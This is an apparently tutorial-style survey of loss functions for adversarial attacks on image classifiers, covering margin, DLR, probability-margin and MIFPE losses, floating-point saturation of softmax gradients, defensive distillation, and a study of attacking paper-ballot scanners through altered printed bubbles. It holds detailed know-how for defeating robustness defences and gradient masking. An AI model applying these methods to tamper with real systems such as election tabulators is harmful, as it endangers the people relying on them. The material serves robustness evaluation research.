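With several classes, the attacker must also choose which margin to reduce. As in the linear case, the rival with the highest score may not be the nearest. Suppose rival A trails the correct class by 2 points and rival B by 3, and the gradient of the margin has a dual norm of 1 for A and 6 for B. The estimated distances are then 2/1 = 2 for A and 3/6 = 0.5 for B.

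Suppose the true class y leads rival A by 2 and rival B by 3. The usual margin loss, max f_k − f_y over all rivals k, selects A because its gap is smaller. But if a perturbation budget of 1 can reduce the margin by an estimated 1 for A and 6 for B, the linear estimate of the lowest margin is 2 − 1 = 1 for A and 3 − 6 = −3 for B, so the attacker should target B.

Dividing each gap by its gradient norm gives the right answer here, and DeepFool picks its rival this way. However, the attacker must compute the gradient of every class score at each step. For a network with 1,000 classes and a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, that is about 150 million numbers per step, or 600 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran FAB, a minimum-norm attack that linearises the boundary with every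 rival. They found computing all the gradients prohibitive for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, so for those datasets they switched to a version that considers one rival at a time.

The ratio is also only a linear estimate, so it can pick the wrong rival if the gradient changes along the way.

### Where the leading rival changes

The margin loss has a kink wherever two rivals tie for the lead, because its gradient switches there from one rival's to the other's. To see the effect, let the input be a single number, let the perturbation δ range from −1 to 1, and let A and B lie in opposite directions:

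m_A = 2 − δ, m_B = 3 + 6δ.

At δ = 0, A is the leading rival, so the attack moves right and ends at δ = 1, where m_A is still 1 and the prediction is correct. The errors lie to the left of δ = −0.5, where the classifier predicts B. An attack targets B, and so reaches these errors, only if it starts to the left of the kink at δ = −1/7. With a random starting point, one run succeeds with a probability of 43%, and at least one of two runs succeeds with a probability of 67%.

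Cross-entropy has no kink because it combines all the rivals, and it does better in this example. At δ = 0 it gives A more weight than B (probabilities of 0.11 and 0.04), but m_B changes six times as fast, so the cross-entropy gradient points left and the attack succeeds. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes no prediction, but it makes A about 22,000 times as probable as B, so the gradient points right and the attack fails. As the scores grow, the direction of the cross-entropy gradient approaches that of the margin loss gradient.

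Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, measured how often the margin loss fails in this way. They drew a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes, and counted only the cases in which an error existed within the budget. An attack on the margin loss with two random starts found an error in 96.16% of these cases. The success rate was 92.39% when only one of the two rivals could win within the budget. With more classes, the attack also became less reliable as the number of reachable rivals fell. This makes it less reliable for testing good classifiers, which leave few rivals within reach.

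### One run for each rival

To address this, Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack runs separately against each rival class k, using f_k − f_y as the objective. A run doesn't have to make k the top class, since the prediction is wrong once k outscores y. They prove that, for a linear classifier and a convex set of allowed perturbations, these runs together always find the worst perturbation. Each objective is affine, so gradient ascent can't stop at a local maximum that isn't global. The margin loss is the maximum of several affine functions, and ascent on it can end on the wrong side of a kink, as in the example.

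The proof doesn't extend to deep networks in general, and Gowal and colleagues can construct cases in which the ordinary attack does better. The best targeted attack (BETA) of Robey and colleagues also solves a smooth optimization problem for each rival class, then keeps the perturbation that gives any rival the largest lead over the correct class.

Croce and Hein compared untargeted and targeted attacks on published defences by robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack. They used Auto-PGD, a projected gradient attack that sets its own step size, and ran it either five times without a target or once against each of the nine highest-scoring rival classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs reduced robust accuracy more for 35 of 36 models. The difference was often two or three percentage points, but for one CIFAR-10 model robust accuracy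 fell from 48.41% with the untargeted runs to 35.93% with the targeted ones.

Part of this gain may come from extra computation, because nine runs use nearly twice as many steps as five. On MNIST, the untargeted runs were stronger for six of nine models, weaker for two and equal for one. Gowal and colleagues got a similar result on a well-known MNIST model, where a carefully tuned ordinary attack reached 88.21% and MultiTargeted reached 88.36%.

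Attacking each rival in a separate run takes nine runs on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues and Croce and Hein shorten the list by keeping the rivals with the highest scores at the original image. This has the same weakness as choosing by gap, because a nearby rival with a low score may be left out. Ranking the rivals by estimated distance once, at the start, would take about 1,000 gradients for ImageNet, roughly as much computation as ten runs of 100 steps.

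A short list of rival classes is easier to justify if most errors go to a few classes. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, ran an untargeted attack on 19 CIFAR-10 models trained for robustness and found that most errors fell between a few pairs of classes. On average, the models mistook 243 of the 1,000 dog images for cats and 162 of the 1,000 plane images for ships, but only 6 plane images for dogs. These pairs look alike or share a background, so the other rivals may be further away. But an untargeted attack that keeps following the leading rival would produce the same pattern.

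Schwinn and colleagues suspected that the attack was at fault and designed a loss, Jitter, that tries more rivals within a single run. It rescales the scores, turns them into probabilities and adds random noise, which changes the weight of each rival from step to step. The attack then maximises the Euclidean distance between the result and the ideal output, which has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. On all 19 models, Jitter gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin loss and Croce and Hein's loss. The median difference from the best of the three was about 0.5 points.

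The largest gain, 13.8 points, was on a model whose scores all lie close to zero. Rescaling alone lowered that model's robust accuracy from 52.34% to 18.29%. Adding the Euclidean distance brought it to 18.13%, and adding noise brought it to 7.54%. So at least on this model, an untargeted attack without noise missed many errors that were possible within the allowed perturbation.

### Probabilities or logits

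A margin can compare the classes' logits or their probabilities. The two versions change sign at the same point, so both are faithful, but their gradients differ. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives in targeted minimum-norm attacks that minimise

‖δ‖ + c·g(x + δ),

where g is the objective and the constant c sets its weight against the size of the perturbation.

The table shows their results for 1,000 MNIST attacks, with the mean ℓ2 size of the successful perturbations and the success rate. In the formulas, u_p is the highest probability among classes other than t, minus p_t, and u_f is the same difference in logits. A superscript plus replaces negative values with zero, and softplus(u) = log(1 + exp(u)) is a smooth version of this operation.

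| Objective | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: based on cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f2: u_p⁺ | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f3: softplus(u_p) − log 2 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4: (0.5 − p_t)⁺ | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5: based on log p_t | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
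| f6: u_f⁺ | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f7: softplus(u_f) − log 2 | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The table gives f1 and f5 only in words because the printed formulas can't be right. The formula for f1 has the wrong sign for an attack towards t, and the formula for f5 takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is undefined because 2p_t − 2 is never positive. f4 is stricter than necessary because it requires p_t to reach one half, and t can be the most likely class with a lower probability.

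The logit margin f6 did best. Cross-entropy always succeeded too, but with perturbations 25% to 29% larger than those of f6. The three objectives built on plain probabilities, f2, f3 and f4, often failed. Their perturbations for the hardest targets are misleadingly small, because they succeeded only in the easiest of those cases. Carlini and Wagner's own figures therefore don't support their claim that cross-entropy is the worst of the seven objectives.

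They argue that logits work better because, with probabilities, no fixed value of c, the constant that weights misclassification against perturbation size, suits the whole search. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, while its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the image and steep near the boundary. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example, which is roughly 500,000 times larger. c therefore has to be huge to move the image at all, but once the image has moved, the same c makes the attack ignore the size of the perturbation. A logit margin keeps the two terms in proportion throughout the search.

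They report this gradient for f1, but the argument fits f4 better. The logarithm in a cross-entropy loss towards the target cancels the flat part of the curve, so the gradient of that loss at the image isn't small.

### Dividing by a second gap

The logit margin still depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the margin by 100 and changes no prediction. Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss,

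DLR = −(f_y − max f_k) / (f_(1) − f_(3)),

where the maximum runs over the rivals, and f_(1) and f_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. The attacker maximises it. Adding a constant to all logits cancels in both differences, and multiplying them by a positive constant cancels in the ratio. For a correct prediction the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it turns positive when the prediction is wrong.

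While the prediction is correct, the numerator is the gap between the largest and second-largest logits. Dividing this gap by itself would always give −1, with no gradient, so the denominator uses the third-largest logit, f_(3), and the loss needs at least three classes. The targeted version replaces max f_k with the target's logit, and f_(3) with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, so it needs at least four classes. The average keeps the loss from being constant when the target class ranks third.

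FAB gets the same invariance by dividing the gap by the norm of the gap's gradient, which grows in the same proportion when the logits are scaled up. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that rescaling or shifting the logits doesn't change the attack's output. Dividing by a gap between logits takes no extra computation, but unlike dividing by the gradient norm, it doesn't estimate the distance to the boundary.

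DLR can also be a poor measure of progress towards an error, even when its threshold correctly identifies one. Logits of 10, 8 and 5, with the correct class first, give −2/5 = −0.4. Logits of 10, 9.9 and 9.9 are much closer to an error but give −1, the lowest possible value. When two rivals tie for second place, raising both equally leaves the loss unchanged, so the attack first has to separate them.

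In practice DLR does well on average. When Croce and Hein used Auto-PGD to attack 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit margin and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models the logit margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The choice of loss made little difference for models trained for ℓ2 robustness.

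DLR wins less often than the averages suggest. In the comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the logit margin was stronger on 16 of 19 models, usually by less than a percentage point. DLR's biggest win was on the model with scores close to zero, which kept 47.78% robust accuracy under the logit margin and 21.33% under DLR. DLR is mainly useful for attacking models whose scores have an unusual scale, where cross-entropy can fail altogether because its gradient rounds to zero.

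### The return of the probability margin

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reuses the margin between probabilities, which did badly as f2. Its probability margin attack (PMA) maximises p_a − p_y within a fixed perturbation budget, where a is the leading rival.

PMA starts from a random point within the budget and takes 100 steps in two stages. The first 25 steps use only one term of the margin, either raising p_a or lowering p_y, switching terms at each restart. The remaining 75 steps use the whole margin. In each stage, the step size starts at twice the budget and shrinks to almost zero. Xie and colleagues took this design from an earlier attack, Margin Decomposition, which uses logits.

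They tested 29 of the most robust models from a public leaderboard. The table gives robust accuracies for one model per dataset. Its first six rows use ordinary projected gradient descent and differ only in the loss.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.31% | 44.09% | 57.26% |
| DLR | 68.31% | 39.69% | 56.69% |
| Logit margin | 68.22% | 39.62% | 56.28% |
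| Probability margin | 68.10% | 39.47% | 54.93% |
| Alternating losses | 67.46% | 39.07% | 54.55% |
| Loss designed to limit rounding errors | 67.51% | 39.05% | 54.57% |
| Margin Decomposition (two stages, logits) | 67.42% | 38.93% | 54.48% |
| PMA (two stages, probabilities) | 67.33% | 38.92% | 54.41% |

The probability margin beat cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on every model. The gain over the best of the three was usually a few tenths of a point on CIFAR-10 and more than a point on ImageNet. But two other losses beat the probability margin on all the CIFAR models. Within PMA's two-stage design, replacing logits with probabilities gained at most 0.55 points, so most of PMA's strength comes from the design. On one ImageNet model, PMA took 3% of AutoAttack's running time and left robust accuracy only 0.11 points higher.

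Xie and colleagues explain the loss's success by its gradient, which equals

p_y ∇(−log p_y) + p_a ∇(log p_a).

The first term is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy, and the second pushes towards the leading rival. The paper argues that the loss combines the advantages of both. This can't be the whole explanation, because the logit margin is the unweighted sum of the same two losses, as the paper also points out, and only the weights p_y and p_a are new.

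The gradient of the logit margin gives no weight to any rival except a. Cross-entropy gives another rival i a weight of p_i/p_a relative to a. The probability margin multiplies this relative weight by d/(1 + d), where d = p_y − p_a. If p_y is 0.67 and p_a is 0.2, the factor is about 0.32, and at the boundary it is zero. An attack on the probability margin therefore pushes toward several rivals at first and concentrates on one as it nears the boundary. The larger gains on ImageNet fit this account, since it has more rival classes, but the ImageNet models also differ in architecture and budget, and none of the experiments isolates the effect.

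The exact weights seem to matter little. Xie and colleagues multiplied p_a by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 in the loss, and robust accuracy under the plain attack changed by less than 0.6 points on all six models they tried. On the three ImageNet models, even the worst factor worked better than the logit margin.

The results are consistent with Carlini and Wagner's objection that no constant c could balance a probability against the size of the perturbation, because a fixed-budget attack has no such constant. PMA also uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it doesn't matter that the whole gradient is small unless it rounds to zero. When Xie and colleagues replaced the sign with Adam, an optimiser that divides each entry by a running estimate of its size, the probability margin still beat the logit margin on all six models.

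Models also differ in confidence. Schwinn and colleagues found an average confidence of 0.666 for 15 of their 19 robust models, and at that level probabilities change readily with the logits. On a network trained without a defence, p_y is often so close to 1 that its gradient nearly vanishes, so the probability margin should do much worse. Xie and colleagues didn't test this, because all their models came from a robustness leaderboard. When a model's confidence is unknown, a logit margin or DLR is the safer first choice.

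### Several losses in one run

An attacker can change losses during the run. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) combines cross-entropy and DLR within Auto-PGD. Its Variant A uses cross-entropy only for the gradient that Auto-PGD computes before its main loop, and DLR for all later steps.

Between the two phases, variant A+ adds a few steps that push the image away from its tenth-ranked class, using the targeted DLR loss with its sign reversed. The tenth-ranked class is hardly a threat, but because the third and fourth logits appear in the denominator, the reversed loss also raises them and lowers the correct class's logit. Ordinary DLR pushes the third logit down, so the extra steps give the attack a wider choice of rivals before DLR narrows it.

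| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s | 44.06% | 213 s |
| DLR | 68.23% | 276 s | 39.59% | 216 s |
| DLR first, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 s | 43.01% | 215 s |
| Variant A | 67.67% | 276 s | 39.00% | 215 s |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 275 s | 38.94% | 215 s |
| Separate targeted runs | 67.29% | 1,938 s | 38.81% | 1,241 s |

On CIFAR-10, Variant A+ closed 84% of the gap between DLR and the targeted runs in about a seventh of their time. Starting with DLR and finishing with cross-entropy was weaker than DLR alone, so the order of the losses matters. One likely reason is that DLR handles tied rivals poorly. Cross-entropy rises when several rivals gain together, so it works better at the start, while DLR concentrates on one rival at the end. Al-Najjar and Jelasity didn't test this explanation.

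PMA may work in a similar way. In its published schedule, the first restart spends the first stage lowering p_y. The gradient of −p_y is p_y times the gradient of cross-entropy, so the two have the same signs. The main results use only one restart, so if the code numbers restarts as the paper does, PMA in those tests amounted to 25 steps of cross-entropy followed by 75 steps of the probability margin. Xie and colleagues used the same two networks as in the table above and reached 67.33% on CIFAR-10 and 38.92% on CIFAR-100, slightly lower than Variant A+ with the same number of steps.

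Separate targeted runs find errors that the single runs miss. Adding them to PMA lowered robust accuracy by 0.05 to 0.52 points on ten CIFAR-10 models. Adding Variant A+ to the targeted runs lowered the CIFAR-10 figure in the table by only 0.04 points, to 67.25%. Running Variant A+ first also saved no time on such a robust model, because it failed on two thirds of the images, which then needed the targeted runs as well. The whole sequence took 2,080 seconds, longer than the targeted runs alone.

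## When the loss gives no gradient: saturated softmax and rounding

An attack on cross-entropy can fail simply because its gradient is too small for the computer to store. Cross-entropy equals −f_y + log Σⱼ exp(f_j), and its derivative with respect to the logit f_k is

p_k − 1 for the correct class, and p_k for every rival.

The vector of these derivatives is the softmax output minus the one-hot label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others). Backpropagation starts from this vector, so if every entry is zero, the input gradient is also zero, regardless of the rest of the network.

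The size of the entries depends on the correct class's lead over all its rivals together,

M = f_y − log Σ exp(f_k), with the sum running over the rivals.

M is the correct class's logit minus the log-sum-exp of the other logits. With two classes, M equals the class margin. With ten, it is at most 2.2 below the smallest class margin. In the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits, the correct class's entry is −exp(−M)/(1 + exp(−M)), and the other entries add up to the same amount with the opposite sign. Once M exceeds a few units, the whole gradient shrinks like exp(−M), or tenfold for every further 2.3 units of M.

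An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack unless it rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack then leaves the image unchanged.

### Two ways to lose a small number

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits and a separate exponent. The exponent lets it represent numbers as small as 10⁻³⁸ at full precision. But near 1, neighbouring numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so adding 10⁻⁹ to 1 gives exactly 1.

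*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this an absorption error. When rounding removes all the other classes' terms from the softmax denominator, the computed loss is exactly zero.

*Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) derives the margin at which this happens, b ln 2 for a format with b significant binary digits. The second kind of loss, underflow, happens when exp(−M) itself is too small for the format. The underflow thresholds in the table come from Yu and Xu's *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023).

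| Format | Margin at which 1 absorbs exp(−M) | Margin at which exp(−M) underflows |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | 7.6 | 16.64 |
| 32-bit (single precision) | 16.6 | 103.28 |
| 64-bit (double precision) | 36.7 | 744.44 |

The two kinds of loss affect different entries of the gradient. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, note that standard software computes the correct class's entry as p_y − 1, which becomes zero at a margin of 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic. The software computes the rivals' entries without adding anything to 1, so they remain usable up to a margin of about 88. This is below the 103.28 in the table because 32-bit numbers below 10⁻³⁸ lose significant digits as they shrink, and some systems round them to zero.

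When the score gap is between 16.6 and 88, the attacker therefore gets a gradient with one part missing, which can point the wrong way. Suppose the model has two inputs, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the rival's score and (1, 2) for the correct class's score. The attack should follow the difference, (1, −1), and an ℓ∞ step of size ε would narrow the gap by 2ε. If the correct class's entry is rounded to zero, the attack follows (2, 1). It raises both inputs by ε, which raises both scores by 3ε and leaves the gap unchanged.

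### The ballot-scanner study

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found vanishing gradients in networks that nobody had designed to resist attacks. The networks classify a bubble on a paper ballot as marked or blank from a greyscale image of 40 by 50 pixels. The assumed attacker is a compromised printing firm that prints ballots with bubbles that look blank to voters but register as marked on the scanner.

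They trained six models: a linear SVM with 2,001 parameters, three convolutional networks (SimpleCNN, VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and two vision transformers (CaiT and Twins) with about 56 million parameters each. No deployed tabulator uses these research models, and they were not meant to reproduce any manufacturer's design.

One training set, Gray-B, contained 42,679 images of clearly blank or filled bubbles. The other, Gray-C, added 423,703 artificial marks close to an optical scanner's threshold. Clear bubbles are so easy to classify that the networks became extremely confident about them.

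Mahmood and colleagues worked through the arithmetic for two similar-looking marks, A and B. For A, ResNet-20 gave the logits 49.218 for "marked" and −48.582 for "blank", a margin of 97.8. The exponentials are 2.4 × 10²¹ and 8.0 × 10⁻²². Adding the second to the first changes nothing after rounding, so the computed probability of "marked" is exactly 1 and its gradient entry is exactly 0. The entry for "blank" should be 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, but it underflows to 0. A 32-bit number can hold that value at reduced precision, so whether it underflows depends on the hardware and software.

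For B, the logits were 18.516 and −18.059, a margin of 36.6. This is also above 16.6, so the entry for "marked" is again zero in 32-bit arithmetic. But the entry for "blank" is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which a 32-bit number can easily represent, so the attack still has a gradient to follow. Losing the other half of the gradient probably does little harm here, because the two logits are almost exact opposites and lowering one tends to raise the other.

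To see how common the problem was, the researchers ran projected gradient descent on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles for three of the models. With ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B, all 1,000 images had a zero gradient at the first step. With SimpleCNN trained on the same data, all 500 marked bubbles had a zero gradient, but none of the blank ones did. The SVM had no zero gradients.

They then used Auto-PGD to compare cross-entropy with the logit margin. They describe the logit margin as a modified DLR, but with two classes they kept only the DLR's numerator. The table gives robust accuracy for the models trained on Gray-C.

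| Model | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Cross-entropy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear SVM | Logit margin | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 0.825 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| SimpleCNN | Logit margin | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.492 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.453 |
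| VGG-16 | Logit margin | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.495 | 0.023 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | Cross-entropy | 0.168 | 0.304 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| ResNet-20 | Logit margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CaiT | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.090 | 0 |
| CaiT | Logit margin | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.092 | 0 |
| Twins | Cross-entropy | 0.243 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twins | Logit margin | 0.011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

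With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so the true robust accuracy is zero. Yet all three convolutional networks kept accuracies of 0.45 to 0.64 under the attack using cross-entropy.

This experiment isolates the effect of rounding unusually well. It has only two classes, so cross-entropy depends only on the class margin, and its exact gradient always points in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. In exact arithmetic, an attack that uses only the gradient's signs would therefore take the same steps under both losses, for a deep network as well as for the SVM. Large differences between the two losses must come from rounding. The SVM's gradients never rounded to zero, and its results are the same under both losses.

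The counts of zero gradients fit this explanation. For SimpleCNN trained on Gray-C, 498 of the 1,000 images had a zero gradient at the start, and robust accuracy under cross-entropy levelled off at about 0.498. For ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B, all images had a zero gradient at the start, and robust accuracy under cross-entropy stayed at 1.000 for every budget. With the logit margin instead, ResNet-20's robust accuracy fell to 0.921 at 32/255, 0.500 at 64/255 and 0 at 255/255.

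For ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C, 179 images started with a zero gradient, close to the fraction that survived the smallest budget (0.168). These initial zero gradients don't explain why robust accuracy rose to 0.644 at larger budgets. Auto-PGD takes larger steps when the budget is larger, so its first steps may move more images to points where the network is completely confident and the gradient is zero. With ordinary projected gradient descent, robust accuracy was 0.166 at every budget.

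FGSM with cross-entropy reduced the Gray-B ResNet-20 to zero accuracy at 255/255, which is impossible if every starting gradient is exactly zero. The study does not explain this discrepancy.

Mahmood and colleagues also perturbed blank bubbles using the logit margin, then printed and scanned them. Printing destroyed much of the perturbation. At 16/255, which they judged imperceptible on paper, the SVM misread all 500 bubbles, CaiT 86%, Twins 16% and ResNet-20 4%, while SimpleCNN and VGG-16 misread none. Even a low success rate can matter in an election. In their example, 12% of voters leave a contest blank and a candidate trails by two points. If the scanner misreads a tenth of the altered bubbles, that candidate wins by about half a point.

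### Saturation in ordinary image classifiers

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, described zero gradients in undefended classifiers as "zero loss" before Mahmood and colleagues, who believed they were the first to observe them. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without any penalty on large weights and attacked it with FGSM at 8/255. The logit margin averaged 7.2 and the gradient length 2.07 where the attack succeeded, compared with 18.7 and 0.034 where it failed.

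A large margin can also mean that an image is far from the boundary, so these averages alone don't show that the gradients caused the attack to fail. Changing the loss gives better evidence. Lee and Chandrakasan tried two changes on the images that had survived the ordinary attack. The first divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax. The second uses the second most likely class as the target instead of the correct label, and minimizes the cross-entropy for that target. When the network is confident, this loss is large and its gradient is almost exactly that of the logit margin.

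| Attack on the small network | Original loss | T = 10 | T = 100 | Second class as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 19.50% | 13.77% | 15.38% | 10.79% |
| FGSM, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 14.04% | 3.51% | 4.51% | 3.08% |
| Projected gradient, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 2.55% | 2.06% | 2.26% | 1.68% |
| Projected gradient, ℓ2, 1.0 | 3.82% | 0.11% | 0.28% | 0.03% |

In the projected gradient rows, the original attack had as many random starts as the altered attack had attempts, so extra attempts don't explain the improvement. FGSM has no random start, and part of its improvement may come from a second attempt. A constant of 100 worked less well than 10, probably because it makes all the probabilities nearly equal. The attack then pushes towards every rival instead of concentrating on the closest ones.

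Saturation can also distort comparisons between networks. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, reduced the effect on FGSM at 4/255 from 8.7 to 4.5 percentage points. Making the network four times wider increased the effect to 19.5 points. In a comparison of widths under an ℓ2 attack, the widest network seemed 10.14 points more robust than the narrowest. After Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for zero loss and for the kinks in ReLU and pooling layers, the difference fell to 0.41 points.

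### Defensive distillation

Researchers first studied saturation closely because of defensive distillation, a defence that caused it and that Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016. Defensive distillation uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before taking exponentials. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, the defender first trains a teacher network at a high temperature and records its output probabilities for the training images. The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature. For deployment, the defender sets the temperature back to 1, which *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) describes as a way to make the predictions more confident.

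*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) explains that training at temperature T makes the logits grow roughly in proportion to T, because they are divided by T before the softmax. To give the correct class a probability of 99% at T = 100, the network needs a logit margin of about 460. When the temperature returns to 1, the margin is no longer divided, and exp(−460) underflows to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The cross-entropy gradient disappears, although changing the temperature does not move the decision boundary. This is an example of gradient masking, in which attacks fail because the gradients are absent or misleading, even though adversarial examples exist.

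Carlini and Wagner's attack on the logits avoided this problem, since a logit margin has no exponentials to underflow. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* later showed that simpler, older targeted attacks also work. This makes sense because the cross-entropy towards a wrong class has a large gradient when the network is confident in the correct one.

Taking gradients from the logits was not enough, however. Papernot and colleagues had tested the defence with an attack that did this, and it failed. According to *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), the attack failed because it treated all changes in the logits as equally important, however little they affected the softmax output. Dividing the logits by T and taking the gradient after the softmax fixed the attack, and the distilled network was then no more secure than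 an ordinary one.

A defender can produce the same effect without special training. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes dividing an ordinary model's logits by a temperature far below 1 at inference. The predictions stay the same, but the model becomes overconfident, which can make the attacker's search fail.

### Dividing by the current margin

A fixed constant can't suit every image, because margins differ between images and change during an attack. Yu and Xu's loss, MIFPE ("minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), therefore rescales the logits at every step, dividing them all by the current gap Δ between the two highest before applying ordinary cross-entropy. The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, the gradient would also include the input's effect on Δ, and with two classes it would be zero, because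 the scaled gap is always 1.

For ballot image A, Δ is 97.8. After the division, the logits differ by 1 and "blank" has a probability of 0.27. The gradient entries for the original logits are −0.27/97.8 and 0.27/97.8, or about −0.0027 and 0.0027. With plain cross-entropy, both were zero. Like DLR, MIFPE takes the same steps if all the logits are multiplied by a constant. Unlike DLR, it also works with two classes and gives every rival class some weight.

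Yu and Xu compared the losses in attacks of 100 steps. The table shows robust accuracy for three CIFAR-10 defences whose gaps they measured. The last column gives the lowest robust accuracy on a public leaderboard, measured with a group of attacks that total at least 4,900 steps.

| Defence | Gap Δ | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR | MIFPE | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | Mostly in the thousands | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
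| TRADES | Up to about 10 | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Hypersphere embedding | Below 1 | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |

Underflow explains the first row. Cross-entropy barely lowered that model's accuracy from its clean value of 81.30%. The logit margin and MIFPE lowered it 39 points further than cross-entropy did, and DLR lowered it 34 points further. The other two models have logit gaps far too small to cause underflow. Yu and Xu attribute cross-entropy's weakness on these models to rounding errors, which they expect to grow as an image nears the decision boundary.

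Their own precision test is evidence against this. When they repeated the attack on the TRADES model in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, the robust accuracy under ordinary cross-entropy hardly changed. If rounding were the main problem, 64-bit arithmetic should have made the attack much stronger.

A likelier explanation is that dividing by Δ changes which rivals the attack pushes towards. When all the logits are close together, ordinary cross-entropy gives nearly equal weight to every rival, including those the attack can't reach. MIFPE spreads the logits out and so concentrates on the highest-scoring rivals, especially near the boundary. With logits of 10, 8 and 7, the rival at 7 gets 61% of the weight of the rival at 8. With logits of 10, 9.8 and 7, the rival at 7 gets less than a millionth of the weight of the rival at 9.8. The probability margin shifts from several rivals to one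 in a similar way.

### Deriving the scale

MIFPE scales the leading gap to 1 because that value worked well in experiments. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the best value mathematically. Let f₍₁₎, f₍₂₎ and so on be the logits in descending order, c the factor that multiplies them, and q₁, q₂ and so on the resulting probabilities. While the prediction is still correct, the gradient of the scaled cross-entropy is

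c Σ qᵢ ∇(f₍ᵢ₎ − f₍₁₎), with i running from 2 to K.

Each difference is a sum of gaps between neighbours in the ranking. For example, f₍₃₎ − f₍₁₎ equals (f₍₃₎ − f₍₂₎) + (f₍₂₎ − f₍₁₎). Collecting the terms by gap gives

c(1 − q₁) ∇(f₍₂₎ − f₍₁₎) + c(1 − q₁ − q₂) ∇(f₍₃₎ − f₍₂₎) + … + c q_K ∇(f₍K₎ − f₍K−1₎).

The first gap appears in the term of every rival, so its coefficient contains the rivals' total probability, 1 − q₁. This is also the gap an untargeted attack has to close. The analysis assumes that rounding adds an error of at most a fixed size to this first term, so the relative error is smallest when c(1 − q₁) is largest. This product is small when c is very small, and also when c is very large, because q₁ then approaches 1. The best value of c therefore lies in between.

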